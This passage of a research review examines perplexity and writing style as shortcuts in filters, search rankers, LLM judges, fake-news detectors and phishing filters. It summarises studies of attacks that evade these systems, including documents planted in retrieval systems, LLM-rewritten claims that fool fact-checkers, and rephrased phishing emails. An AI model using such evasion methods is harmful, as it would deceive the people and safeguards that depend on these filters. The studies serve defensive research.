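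When attacks are rare, most of the inputs that a fairly accurate filter rejects can still be harmless. In a separate test, Alshaalan and Rodrigues used a stream of 17,297 prompts, 724 of them (4.2%) adversarial. A filter that caught every attack in that stream but also rejected 10% of the harmless prompts would block about 1,660 harmless prompts, or some 70% of everything it rejected. Many of these would probably come from users who write in an unusual way.

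The relation between perplexity and attack can also reverse from one subject to another. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, tested a perplexity filter on systems that retrieve documents to help a language model answer questions. The filter had to separate documents planted by an attacker from harmless retrieved ones. Its AUC was 0.548 on Natural Questions, a set of general factual questions, and 0.760 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On FiQA, which covers financial advice, it was 0.197, well below the 0.5 expected from chance.

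The AUC of 0.197 on FiQA means that a planted document had higher perplexity than a harmless one in only about 20% of random pairs. A filter that rejected low perplexity instead of high would have an AUC of 0.803. Perplexity therefore separates planted from harmless documents better on FiQA than on Natural Questions, where the filter was close to chance, but the filter rejects the wrong end of the range. Its operator would need labelled examples from the same subject to discover that the rule should be reversed.

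A likely reason is that language models wrote the planted documents, which gives them the low perplexity that detectors use to identify machine-written text. Whether their perplexity is relatively high or low depends on the harmless documents around them. Natural Questions and HotpotQA draw their documents from Wikipedia, whose regular style language models predict well. FiQA's documents come from more informal online discussions of personal finance. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it does not account for the difference between the two Wikipedia-based sets. On FiQA, a filter that rejected the documents with the highest perplexity would mainly remove advice written by people.

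## Search rankers and model judges: a test of perplexity as a cause

A search ranker scores each document's relevance to a query and sorts the documents by score. Cutting off the list at a minimum score or after a fixed number of results turns the ranker into a classifier. For example, a system that passes only the top five documents to a language model divides the collection into used and unused documents. If two documents have the same content in different words and the ranker keeps only one of them, its decision depends on wording.

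Neural rankers tend to place a document that a language model has rewritten above the human original, a sensitivity called source bias. Most rankers turn the query and the document into vectors, called embeddings, and score the match by the vectors' dot product. When both versions appear in one list, even a tiny difference in score decides which comes first. Machine-written text usually has low perplexity, so perplexity is an obvious possible cause of the bias. In *Perplexity-Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) tried to establish that it is the cause.

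### Rewriting at different temperatures

Wang and colleagues first used Llama 2 to rewrite documents at several sampling temperatures. A higher temperature makes a model pick unlikely tokens more often, which raises the perplexity of its text. The documents came from DL19 (general web search), TREC-COVID (biomedical research) and SCIDOCS (scientific papers), and each was relevant to a known query. They measured perplexity with BERT.

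The ranker ANCE gave lower scores to documents rewritten at higher temperatures. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 in all three collections, and two other rankers showed a similar pattern. The content apparently stayed the same. For each collection and temperature, annotators compared 20 rewritten documents with their originals without knowing which was which, and judged at least 19 of the 20 pairs equally relevant to the query.

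One model wrote all the rewritten texts, so a difference between human and machine authorship cannot explain the trend. But the correlations appear to be between averages, one for each temperature, so most of the variation between individual documents has cancelled out. They also show how closely the points follow a line, not how steep the line is. Temperature may change other features too, such as word rarity.

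### Document source as an instrument

An ordinary regression of score on perplexity would be misleading because a document's subject affects both. Wang and colleagues drew a causal graph in which a document's source (human or machine) and its meaning both affect its perplexity. The meanings of the document and the query determine the document's true relevance to the query, which affects the ranker's score. The graph also has an arrow from perplexity to the score, and they wanted to measure its strength.

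The test used an instrumental variable, which must change perplexity, be unrelated to the document's meaning, and affect the score only through perplexity. The instrument was the document's source (original or rewritten), on the grounds that a rewritten document means the same as its original.

The estimate takes two regressions, a procedure called two-stage least squares. The first predicts perplexity $P$ from source $S$, which is 1 for a machine-written document and 0 for a human one. The second predicts the ranker's score $R$ from the predicted perplexity $\hat P$ instead of the measured one:

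$$P=\beta_0+\beta_1 S+\text{error},\qquad R=\gamma_0+\beta_2\hat P+\text{error}$$

The coefficient $\beta_2$ is the estimated effect of one unit of perplexity on the score. An asterisk marks estimates with a p-value below 0.05:

| Ranker | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −9.32* | −1.69* | −2.44 |
| RoBERTa | −28.15* | 2.42 | −6.42* |
| ANCE | −0.52* | 0.09 | −0.23 |
| TAS-B | −0.96* | −0.48* | −0.39 |
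| Contriever | −0.02 | −0.05* | −0.02 |
| coCondenser | −0.69* | −0.32* | −0.26 |

Ten of the 18 estimates are significant, and all ten are negative, as the perplexity explanation predicts. Chance alone would produce about one significant estimate. However, only one of the six estimates on SCIDOCS is significant. The sizes of the estimates cannot be compared between rankers, because each ranker scores on its own scale.

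### What else rewriting changes

With an instrument that has only two values, two-stage least squares reduces to a simple ratio:

$$\hat\beta_2=\frac{\text{mean score of machine versions}-\text{mean score of human versions}}{\text{mean perplexity of machine versions}-\text{mean perplexity of human versions}}$$

For TAS-B on DL19, rewriting at temperature 0 lowered mean perplexity by 0.44 on the paper's scale, and the coefficient in that run was −0.81. The rewritten documents therefore scored about 0.36 higher on average. The method attributes this entire increase to perplexity. Dividing the same 0.36 by the difference in mean length or mean Flesch score would give an "effect" of length or readability that was about as significant, as long as rewriting reliably changes that feature too.

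Rewriting changes a text's length. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, found that the Llama 2 rewrites in a standard collection were 5.6% shorter than the originals for the web passages that DL19 uses, 16.1% shorter for TREC-COVID and 4.6% shorter for SCIDOCS. They then had another model, Qwen2.5, write versions longer than the originals.

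The preference score is the human-written share of the top five results minus the machine-written share, with higher places given more weight. It runs from −1 (all machine) to 1 (all human). Averaged over 14 datasets and five rankers trained on relevance labels, the preference for machine text shrank from −0.105 with the shorter rewrites to −0.047 with the longer ones. Length may account for about half of the preference, although using a different model to write the texts could explain some of the change. Some preference remained on most datasets even though the machine versions were now longer than the human ones.

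To separate the effect of perplexity from those of length and vocabulary, an experimenter would need several rewrites of each document, some that change perplexity but keep length and readability the same, and others that change length but keep perplexity the same. One instrument can identify only one effect, so the experiment needs at least as many instruments as suspected causes. An extra instrument also allows a check on the third condition. If source and temperature both affect the score only through perplexity, they should give the same coefficient.

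The published coefficients allow a rough version of that check. For the BERT ranker on SCIDOCS, rewriting at temperature 0 lowered perplexity by 0.41 with a coefficient of −2.29, so the rewritten documents scored 0.939 higher than the originals. At temperature 0.6, the figures were 0.38 and −2.46, so they scored 0.935 higher. The higher temperature therefore raised perplexity by 0.03 but lowered scores by only 0.004, whereas a true effect of −2.29 would have produced a drop of about 0.07. The coefficients are rounded, but even with the most favourable rounding, the effect estimated from temperature is only about a third of the effect estimated from source.

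The paper gives no margins of error for these figures, so the check is not conclusive, but it suggests that most of the score difference comes from something the machine versions share at every temperature. The result is also consistent with the strong correlations in the first experiment, because points can lie close to a nearly flat line.

### Correcting scores for perplexity

Wang and colleagues used their estimate to correct the rankings, in a method they call Causal Diagnosis and Correction. It subtracts the supposed effect of perplexity from each score:

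$$\tilde R=R-\hat\beta_2 P$$

Because $\hat\beta_2$ is usually negative, documents with high perplexity gain the most from the correction. The researchers estimated the coefficient for each ranker from 128 training examples for DL19, used it in all three collections, and corrected the top ten results.

They measured ranking quality with NDCG, which rewards a ranker for putting relevant documents near the top. They computed it once with only the human versions counted as relevant and once with only the machine versions. Source bias is the difference as a percentage of the average of the two, so it runs from −200 to 200 and is negative when the ranker favours machine text. The table gives the bias in the top three results before and after the correction:

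| Ranker | DL19 | TREC-COVID | SCIDOCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | −23.7 → 5.9 | −39.6 → −18.4 | −2.9 → 29.2 |
| RoBERTa | −36.3 → 4.5 | −48.1 → −10.5 | −30.9 → 32.1 |
| ANCE | −21.0 → 35.0 | −33.6 → −1.9 | −1.6 → 26.3 |
| TAS-B | −49.2 → −10.0 | −73.4 → −37.4 | −1.9 → 23.5 |
| Contriever | −21.9 → −5.3 | −62.3 → −31.3 | −7.0 → 1.6 |
| coCondenser | −19.0 → 9.6 | −68.0 → −45.4 | −6.0 → 1.1 |

The correction always moved the ranking towards human text, but in five of the 18 cases it left a larger bias in the other direction. Four of the five were on SCIDOCS, where three of the four rankers had shown almost no bias before the correction. Ranking quality changed by less than two points in every case except BERT on TREC-COVID, which lost almost eight.

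A successful correction is poor evidence that perplexity caused the bias. Raising the scores of high-perplexity documents mostly helps human-written ones, whatever the ranker was responding to. RoBERTa on TREC-COVID illustrates this. Its estimated effect there was positive, though not significant, which means that the rewritten documents scored lower than the originals on average. Yet they dominated the top three results, and the correction borrowed from DL19 still removed most of that advantage. (TREC-COVID has hundreds of relevant documents per query, so an average over all of them can differ from what happens at the top.)

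Huang and colleagues reduced the bias without using perplexity. They averaged the difference between the embeddings of machine-written and human-written versions of documents, then removed the direction of this average difference from every document's embedding. Across five datasets and five rankers, this left 51% of the original bias, compared with 65% for the perplexity correction.

### The gradient explanation

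Why would a ranker respond to perplexity in the first place? Wang and colleagues point to how rankers are built. Most start from a masked language model such as BERT, which developers then train further to match queries with relevant documents. Let $\mathcal L_1$ be the loss for restoring hidden words, which is low when a document is predictable, and let $\mathcal L_2$ be the negative of the relevance score. Under certain conditions, the gradients of the two losses with respect to the document's embedding $d^{\text{emb}}$ point in similar directions:

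$$\frac{\partial \mathcal L_2}{\partial d^{\text{emb}}}=K\odot\frac{\partial \mathcal L_1}{\partial d^{\text{emb}}}$$

Here $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication, and every entry of $K$ is positive. A small change to the embedding that makes the document more predictable should therefore also raise its relevance score. So if a machine rewrite makes every token more predictable, then, to a first approximation, it scores higher than the original.

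The proof assumes that the ranker averages the embeddings of a document's tokens and that the part of the model that restores words is a single, nearly linear layer. A query's averaged embedding must also point in the same direction as a relevant document's, and the rows of the layer's weight matrix must be at right angles to each other and have length one. Finally, training for search must leave the layer able to turn an embedding back into its document. Taken literally, this last condition would let the layer recover every document perfectly, giving them all the same minimal perplexity. The theorem is better read as an argument for why the two tasks might be linked than as proof that they are linked in real rankers.

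Wang and colleagues also tested whether rankers that are better at restoring hidden words rank better, as the theorem implies. Five of their six rankers fitted the pattern, with Contriever the exception. This is modest support, because a model that understands language better would probably rank better whether or not the gradients are aligned.

### Retraining the rankers

The gradient argument does not depend on what the training documents look like, and Wang and colleagues call source bias inherent to rankers of this type. If so, the bias should appear whatever data the ranker is trained on. Xion and Nejdl (2026) tested this in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* by training the same rankers on different data. They first reproduced the bias in rankers trained on MS MARCO, a large set of web queries with passages labelled as relevant. Wang and colleagues'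 rankers had also been trained on such labels.

Contriever also exists in an earlier version that has learned from unlabelled text only. Xion and Nejdl compared it with versions trained on MS MARCO, on human-written documents from the test collection's own subject, and on Llama 2 rewrites of those documents. The test collections were SciFact, which pairs scientific claims with abstracts, and a version of Natural Questions. The bias, measured as before but for the top result only, was:

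| Contriever's training | SciFact | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled text only | 19.9 | 17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
| Human documents on the same subject | −16.5 | 96.4 |
| Machine rewrites of those documents | −57.1 | −49.7 |

With the same encoder, the preference reversed depending on the training data, so it cannot be inherent to the architecture. But Xion and Nejdl's claim that MS MARCO consistently shifts rankings towards machine text is too strong. After training on MS MARCO, seven of eight combinations of ranker and dataset favoured machine text, but three of the eight had favoured it more strongly before. Some rankers also became much worse at search, which makes their percentages unstable. One fell from an NDCG of 24.7 to 3.0 on the human documents in SciFact.

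Huang and colleagues ran a similar experiment with more datasets, testing three encoders on 14 datasets before and after training on MS MARCO. After training, the number of encoder-dataset combinations that favoured machine text rose from 16 to 38 out of 42.

They trace this to a class disparity in the labels. In MS MARCO, passages labelled as relevant have lower perplexity than the rest, by about 0.21 standard deviations, perhaps because they often come from well-edited pages. Machine rewrites also have lower perplexity than their originals, by 0.27 standard deviations. A ranker trained only on human text could therefore learn that polished writing tends to be relevant, and then apply this shortcut to machine-written text.

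To test the explanation, Huang and colleagues changed how they chose the irrelevant passages for training. When they used passages relevant to other queries, both sides of the comparison were equally polished, and the average preference was −0.023. Adding one similar-looking passage from the whole collection for each query strengthened the preference to −0.097, and using only such passages strengthened it to −0.109. Search quality was slightly lower in the first setup (0.475) than in the other two (0.493 and 0.487).

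This repair is like the one McCoy and colleagues made with the HANS patterns, and it is better evidence than a correction applied after training. But it balanced every feature that distinguishes relevant passages from the rest, not just perplexity, and borrowed passages are easier to reject because they answer a different question. The experiment supports the idea that the relevance labels contain a shortcut, but it doesn't identify which feature the ranker uses.

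Two more direct tests of perplexity found little effect. Across 57.6 million query-document pairs, Huang and colleagues found correlations of −0.033 to −0.021 between perplexity and score, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Subject matter dominates the scores when the pairs are this varied, so a small effect could still determine which of two versions of the same document scores higher.

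Xion and Nejdl compared such versions directly. They attached BERT's word-restoring layer to each trained ranker to measure perplexity with the ranker's own encoder, then counted how often the version with lower perplexity got the higher score. The share was near or below the 50% expected by chance. It was only 46.1% for the Contriever trained on MS MARCO and tested on SciFact, even though that ranker favoured machine text there. The result counts against perplexity as the cause, unless training had changed the encoder so much that BERT's layer no longer measured predictability properly.

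Rankers that match words without a neural network vary in their preferences, according to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025). This result is consistent with both the gradient explanation and the training-label explanation. The retraining experiments suggest that the labels are the main source of the bias, and that perplexity is one of several features a ranker might learn from them.

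### Language models as judges

Developers often use a language model as a judge to grade a text or pick the better of two answers. Judges tend to favour their own output, which is called self-preference bias. A model's own text usually has low perplexity under that model, so a judge could favour the text because it is predictable, without recognising it as its own.

Wataoka and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, grouped pairs of answers by the difference in their perplexity under the judge. For each group, they compared how often the judge and human raters chose the first answer. The human baseline is needed because predictable (low-perplexity) answers may also be better. Every judge's choices depended on perplexity more than the human raters' did, whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that predictability, rather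 than authorship, may explain self-preference.

Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar preference for low perplexity when models graded news summaries from the SummEval dataset. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, found that models that graded grammar corrections and sentences written from structured data overrated texts to which they gave high probability and underrated improbable ones. Adding some of the most badly misjudged cases to the prompt as worked examples reduced the bias and improved the grading.

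These results are correlations between perplexity and judgement. The human baseline removes the part of the correlation that people share, but a model judge could also be responding to length, tone or formatting that varies with perplexity. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), for example, tried to reduce self-preference by addressing response style and the data used in the last stage of training.

Later tests that compared texts of similar perplexity found that some bias remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) sorted answers into four groups by their perplexity under each of nine open judges. If perplexity fully explained self-preference, the bias should disappear within each group. In the group with the lowest perplexity, the self-preference ratio, where 1 means no bias, was 1.48 on programming tasks and 1.03 on health questions. The programming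 result suggests that perplexity is not the only cause, although a judge's own answers may still be the most predictable ones within their group. The higher groups contained too few of the judges' own answers to give reliable results.

The same study asked the judges which answers they had written. On programming tasks, the ratio was 1.88 for the answers they recognised as their own. This suggests that recognition is a cause, although a judge may recognise its own answers partly because they are predictable.

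*Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) examined a model judge that chose between answers in different languages. The judge's preference correlated with the difference in log-perplexity at only about −0.3 to −0.4, which leaves at least 84% of the variation unexplained. At equal perplexity, the judge still favoured English answers over Chinese ones. But perplexities in different languages are not directly comparable, so equal values do not mean the answers are equally fluent.

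In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), Gemini 1.5 Pro showed no strong preference for machine text when it graded the relevance of human-written documents and of versions rewritten by a language model. The rewritten documents did not get higher grades than the human-written ones, and slightly more of them got low grades. Gemini had only a few grades to choose from, so a small advantage would rarely change a document's grade, but in a ranked list it can decide which of two nearly identical documents comes first.

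## False-news and phishing filters: the same message in another style

Filters for false news and phishing can learn to rely on style, because the two classes in their training data usually come from different sources. The real news often comes from agencies and established newspapers, and the fake news from tabloids and hoax sites. Phishing collections are full of old scams with spelling mistakes, while the legitimate emails often come from a single company. Style therefore helps predict the label, even though true reports can be sensational and legitimate emails can contain misspellings.

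A filter that relied on tone would pass a false story written like a newspaper report and block a true one written like a tabloid.

### When every machine-written article is fake

Su, Zhuo and colleagues (2023), in *Fake News Detectors are Biased against Texts Generated by Large Language Models*, tested ten detectors built on models such as BERT and RoBERTa. They trained the detectors on human-written real news, human-written fake news and fake news written by ChatGPT. The human-written articles came from two collections of fact-checked stories, GossipCop (celebrities) and PolitiFact (politics). The table gives the detectors' average accuracy, with the lowest and highest values in brackets.

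| Test articles | Celebrity news | Political news |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, real | 87% (80–93) | 69% (30–91) |
| Human-written, fake | 66% (56–78) | 50% (30–68) |
| Machine-written, fake | 99% (98–100) | 100% (99–100) |

On political news, the average detector labelled 50% of the human-written fake articles as fake, but also 31% of the real ones, so it separated the two poorly. It still caught nearly every machine-written fake. The percentages are consistent with a test on every article in the political set, so the detectors had presumably trained only on celebrity news. Their ability to detect machine-written fakes transferred to politics much better than their ability to detect human-written ones.

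The result is likely given the training data, although Su and colleagues describe it as surprising. All the machine-written articles in that data were fake, so signs of machine writing reliably indicated fake news. To test whether the detectors used those signs, the team had ChatGPT paraphrase real news. The detectors did much worse on the paraphrases than on the human-written originals, and tended to call machine-written text fake whether or not it was true.

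They then added paraphrased real news to the training data, so that both labels included machine-written text. This narrowed the gap and improved accuracy on both human-written and machine-written news. As with HANS, the improvement is good evidence that the detectors had used something about machine-written text, but it doesn't show which features mattered, because the added data balanced many at once. They also reduced the bias by training two simpler detectors on selected linguistic features. This supports the idea that the detectors used style as a shortcut, but doesn't show that perplexity was the feature responsible.

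Outside the laboratory, machine authorship may still be some evidence that an article is false. Su and colleagues cite an estimate that, in the period to April 2023, the number of machine-written articles grew by 342% on misinformation sites and 79% on mainstream ones. A detector that relied on this difference would become less accurate as more legitimate newsrooms used language models.

### Real news as a tabloid, fake news as a broadcaster

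Wu, Guo and Hooi (2023), in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing*, changed the style of both classes. A language model rewrote the real test articles in the manner of a tabloid and the fake ones in the manner of a mainstream broadcaster. Besides PolitiFact and GossipCop, they used Labeled Unreliable News (LUN), a dataset in which the label depends on the type of outlet. Ten of their 13 detectors had trained on labelled news. The other three were language models that judged articles from a prompt, without any examples. The table gives the average loss of F1, in percentage points:

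| Detectors | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten trained detectors | 12.0 | 4.0 | 24.2 |
| Three prompted language models | 26.0 | 17.9 | 23.4 |

The largest drop was Llama 2's on LUN, from 71.0 to 32.6. That is 38 points, or more than half of the original score, although the paper describes it as a 38% decrease.

The trained detectors' performance fell most on LUN, where labels are tied to outlets, and least on GossipCop, where real and fake stories are both celebrity news. Detectors that had learned house style from their training data would be expected to show this pattern, but it is only suggestive because the three datasets also differ in other ways.

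A class disparity in the three datasets cannot explain the prompted models' losses, because those models were not trained on the labels. Their losses on PolitiFact and GossipCop were also much larger than those of the trained detectors. The prompted models may have learned in pretraining that sensational writing is often unreliable, or they may simply have been easier to confuse. If the sensitivity came from pretraining, balancing the news datasets would not remove it.

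The attack combines two kinds of change, so its overall F1 does not show whether more fake articles passed or more real ones were rejected. Rewriting by a language model can also affect a detector regardless of the chosen style. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, 2026) compared sensational or emotional rewrites with neutral ones, using three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters as prompted detectors on three false-news benchmarks. The sensational and emotional versions caused nearly all the damage. Under the strongest attack, the models did worse than random guessing, but their confidence was unchanged.

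Singh's neutral rewrites serve as a control. A machine also wrote these versions, so machine authorship alone cannot explain the drop in the classifiers' performance. A publisher of false stories would want them to sound neutral, and neutral rewriting reduced performance only a little. The greater risk may be that these models misclassify true reports written in an excited tone.

*Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* (2026) examined why language models wrongly flag legitimate celebrity gossip as fake more often than hard news. If tone were the reason, rewriting the gossip in the style of hard news should reduce these errors, but it did not do so consistently across 50 real articles. DeepSeek-V3.2 called 10% of them fake both before and after the rewriting, while GPT-5.2 went from 22% to 32%.

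DeepSeek-V3.2's error rate stayed at 10%, but it corrected three of its five errors and made three new ones, so its prediction change rate was 12%. GPT-5.2 corrected two errors and made seven new ones, for a rate of 18%. With so few articles, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur by chance about 18% of the time. The rewording affected some decisions, but there is little evidence that a sober style made true stories more believable. The models may have been reacting to the subject, which the rewording did not change.

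"Style" can also cover several separate sensitivities. *MANTIS* (2026) changes, one at a time, an article's writing style, its emotional expression and the way it encourages readers to spread it. It found 41 failures specific to style, 42 to emotion and 82 to the encouragement to spread the article. A test that changed only the tone from tabloid to newspaper would have missed many of them.

### Training on several styles

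To reduce the sensitivity, Wu and colleagues built a detector called SheepDog. For each training article, a language model produces one version in a reliable-sounding style and one in an unreliable-sounding style. The detector predicts a label for the original, $\tilde y$, and for the two versions, $\tilde y_R$ and $\tilde y_F$. Training then penalises differences between the predictions:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{style}}=\frac{1}{2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(\tilde y_R,\tilde y)+\mathrm{KL}(\tilde y_F,\tilde y)\right]$$

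KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. A second loss penalises wrong labels on the originals. Without it, a detector could minimise the first loss by giving every article the same answer. A third part trains the detector to predict the reasons another language model assigned for calling an article fake, such as a lack of credible sources.

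The original real and fake articles still differ in tone, so tone still predicts the correct label among them. But a detector that relied on tone would classify the three versions of an article differently, which would increase its style loss. Wu and colleagues report that SheepDog was significantly more robust than existing detectors in several restyling tests, and that it consistently improved results when they combined it with different language models. This supports the view that much of the sensitivity comes from training and that varied examples can reduce it. Since SheepDog also learns from the assigned reasons, its overall gain does not measure the effect of varied styles alone.

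### Claims checked against evidence

Some systems check a claim against evidence from the web or a database instead of classifying it by its style. Tone should affect these systems less, but rewording the claim can still change the results of the search or the comparison.

In *CAMOUFLAGE*, Bethany, Vishwamitra and colleagues (2025) attacked four such systems with a language model that rewrote 500 short political claims, sampled from a dataset built on PolitiFact's fact-checks. The model had up to ten tries per claim, and its only feedback after each was whether the system's verdict was still correct. Two of the systems, ICL and Verifact, follow published academic designs. The other two are ClaimBuster, an older public fact-checking service, and Sonar, a model from the search company Perplexity, whose name is unrelated to the perplexity measure.

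The team measured the successful rewrites with GPT-2 perplexity, the Flesch score and the edit distance between parse trees, which is zero when two sentences have the same tree:

| Claims | Attack success rate | GPT-2 perplexity | Flesch Reading Ease | Parse-tree distance | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | – | 207.2 | 64.4 | – | 103 |
| Altered, ICL | 30.4% | 73.1 | 39.9 | 0.329 | 159 |
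| Altered, Verifact | 40.3% | 101.3 | 39.6 | 0.321 | 155 |
| Altered, ClaimBuster | 97.0% | 110.6 | 43.5 | 0.305 | 132 |
| Altered, Sonar | 20.0% | 88.8 | 43.3 | 0.327 | 148 |

The altered claims had lower perplexity under GPT-2 but were harder to read by the Flesch measure, so the text became simpler by one measure and more complex by the other. A filter that rejected high-perplexity text would have been more likely to reject the originals. Bethany and colleagues attribute the lower perplexity to machine authorship. The altered claims were also longer, which probably contributed by giving GPT-2 more context.

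They interpret the fall in the Flesch score as a sign that the systems handle complex wording poorly. But they measured only successful rewrites, and the attacking model was told to add subtle complexity, so the fall may be a by-product of the attack. Readability does not explain the differences between systems either. Altered claims had almost the same Flesch score for ClaimBuster and Sonar, although the attack succeeded on 97% of claims against one and 20% against the other.

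ClaimBuster's 97% also needs a qualification. For the altered claims, it often returned a result of not enough information, which Bethany and colleagues counted as an error. That result fails to catch a false claim, but it is less serious than labeling the claim true.

The systems' accuracy on the original statements is another weak point. About 85% of the statements in the full dataset are false, so a system could reach that accuracy by always answering "false". On the sample, Sonar scored 86.2%, Verifact 82.4%, ICL 71.2% and ClaimBuster 61.0%. Some verdicts that the attack overturned may therefore have been based on a tendency to answer "false" rather than on good evidence.

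Older word-substitution attacks such as TextFooler succeeded on at most 3.9% of claims against ICL, Verifact and Sonar, and 26.6% against ClaimBuster. Bethany and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is not entirely fair because the older attacks had to use a substitute model to choose their edits.

### Added ambiguity and the original label

The altered claims contained more hedging words, such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Hedging can change whether a claim is true. "The mayor sold the park" is false if no sale took place, but "The mayor reportedly sold the park" is arguably true if a newspaper said so. A system that labels the first claim false and the second true may therefore be correct in both cases.

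Bethany and colleagues tried to exclude changes of meaning. Each rewrite had to pass two measures of similarity and two checks by a language model, with cut-offs based on 200 pairs that three people had judged. None of the rewrites that the judges rejected passed all the checks, but the team had chosen the cut-offs on those same pairs to avoid that error, so new pairs would be a fairer test. The judges also had to decide only whether the central idea was the same, regardless of style or level of detail. A rewrite that hedges a claim can pass that test and still deserve a different verdict from a fact-checker. The success rates are therefore upper limits on the systems' sensitivity to wording alone, as they are for other edits that may change the correct label.

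The experiment's best evidence about complexity comes from a defence. A language model simplified the altered claims before the systems checked them:

| System | Flesch score of altered claims, before → after | Attack success rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| ICL | 39.9 → 52.9 | 30.4% → 10.6% |
| Verifact | 39.6 → 53.3 | 40.3% → 20.8% |
| ClaimBuster | 43.5 → 55.7 | 97.0% → 58.3% |
| Sonar | 43.3 → 55.0 | 20.0% → 10.4% |

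Simplification recovered a little over half of the lost reading ease for every system and reduced the attack's success rates by 40% to 65%. This is better evidence than the earlier correlation because it shows decisions changing after a deliberate change to the text. But the simplifier also removed ambiguous qualifiers, so the improvement could come as much from restoring a definite claim as from shorter words and sentences. The attack had also selected wordings that fooled each system, and almost any further rewording might undo some of that effect. Neutral paraphrases of equal difficulty would have served as a control.

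A service that used this defence would have to simplify honest claims too. In experiments by Anschütz and colleagues, simplification alone changed about a fifth of classifiers' predictions, so its effect on honest claims matters as much as its effect on attacks.

### Old scams and office mail

Phishing datasets contain some of the clearest differences between classes. In *Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails*, Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues (2025) trained filters on phishing emails from 2005 to 2014 and legitimate emails exchanged by employees of the energy company Enron between 1997 and mid-2001. Because every legitimate email is older than every phishing email, a filter could do well by recognising the vocabulary of a period, or of Enron's business, while learning little about deception.

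The best filter reached an F1 of about 99% on held-out emails from the same years. On phishing from 2015 to 2024 and Enron emails from 2001 and 2002, the best scores were 84% to 87%, depending on how the team cleaned the text. Later phishing explains only part of the drop, because the filters also flagged more legitimate emails. The reported precision and recall imply that the best filters flagged about 0.1% of legitimate emails in the first test and 3.6% to 5.5% in the second, although those emails came from the same company only months later. The filters had apparently relied on patterns in Enron's earlier emails that did not last, perhaps because the company's collapse changed what its employees wrote about.

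Misspellings are a familiar sign of old scams, so a filter might depend on them. Kulal and colleagues trained one set of filters on ordinary cleaned text and another on text in which a program had also corrected spelling and separated run-together words. They applied the same corrections to the test emails. The best score on held-out emails rose from 99.2% to 99.5% with the corrections, which suggests that the filters didn't depend on the mistakes.

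The filters therefore did not need spelling mistakes to classify the emails, even if mistakes were more common in one class. The filters trained on uncorrected text may still have used them. The second set learned from corrected text, so it could rely on other cues. Testing the first set on corrected emails, without retraining, would show whether those filters used the mistakes.

Kulal and colleagues' results on later emails are more mixed than their conclusion that the corrections consistently improved detection. F1 rose for nine of the 15 combinations of filter and text representation and fell for six, including the one that had scored highest.

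### Rephrased phishing and retraining

Afane, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Next-Generation Phishing*, tested what happens when a language model rephrases phishing emails. They kept the sender and changed only the subject and body. GPT-4o rewrote the emails either from instructions alone or with three examples to follow. These are the numbers missed out of 600 phishing emails from one collection:

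| Filter | Originals | Rephrased from instructions | Rephrased with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 11 | 41 | 117 |
| Proofpoint | 8 | 46 | 95 |
| SpamAssassin | 24 | 55 | 135 |
| Naive Bayes | 33 | 82 | 182 |
| Support vector machine | 45 | 67 | 179 |
| Logistic regression | 31 | 85 | 140 |

Gmail's overall accuracy fell from 96.8% to 88.0%, which understates the change because half of the test emails were legitimate and stayed the same. Gmail caught 589 phishing emails at first and 106 fewer after rephrasing with examples, an attack success rate of 18%. On a second collection, mostly financial scams, adding examples made little further difference. Gmail missed 49 of 400 emails without them and 51 with them.

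Afane and colleagues found that the original emails contained many words common in scams, while the rephrased ones used more words typical of routine account messages. Naive Bayes and logistic regression, as used here, judge an email by its words, so the new vocabulary must account for much of their drop in performance. How the commercial filters work is less clear. The study did not measure perplexity, readability or syntax, so it supports only the broader conclusion that wording matters.

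The team then retrained the three simpler filters on data that included rephrased phishing. Accuracy on rephrased phishing rose by 10.9 percentage points for logistic regression, 10.4 for naive Bayes and 12.9 for the support vector machine, which reached 94.4%. But this test contained no legitimate emails, so a filter that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

The retraining may also have created a new shortcut. The team added machine-written phishing but apparently no machine-written legitimate emails, so the filter could have learned to treat polished machine prose as a sign of phishing, much as machine writing always meant "fake" in the false-news data. It could then catch more rephrased scams but also block an invitation that an employee wrote with a language model. Adding rephrased legitimate emails to the training data, as Su and colleagues did with real news, would make that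 cue less useful. Including such emails in the test would show whether the problem exists.

### One set of messages, three ways of rewriting

Comparisons between human-written and machine-written phishing often use different messages, so a difference in detection may come from the subject or the dataset. To avoid this, *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a review of machine-generated phishing, compared three rewritten versions of the same 1,600 messages. One procedure let a language model rewrite fairly freely, another mainly replaced words with synonyms, and the third followed set rules. Detector outcomes differed significantly between the three (q < 0.001, where q is a p-value corrected for the number of tests).

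Six of the ten detectors did worse with free rewriting than with synonym replacement, and four did better. Chen and colleagues report the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect classification and about 0 for guessing. From synonym replacement to free rewriting, the coefficient fell from 0.57 to 0.01 for ScamLLM and from 0.74 to 0.46 for SecureNet, but rose from 0.23 to 0.42 for SpamAssassin. These coefficients also depend on how each detector handled legitimate messages, so they are a less direct comparison than the test on the 1,600 phishing messages.

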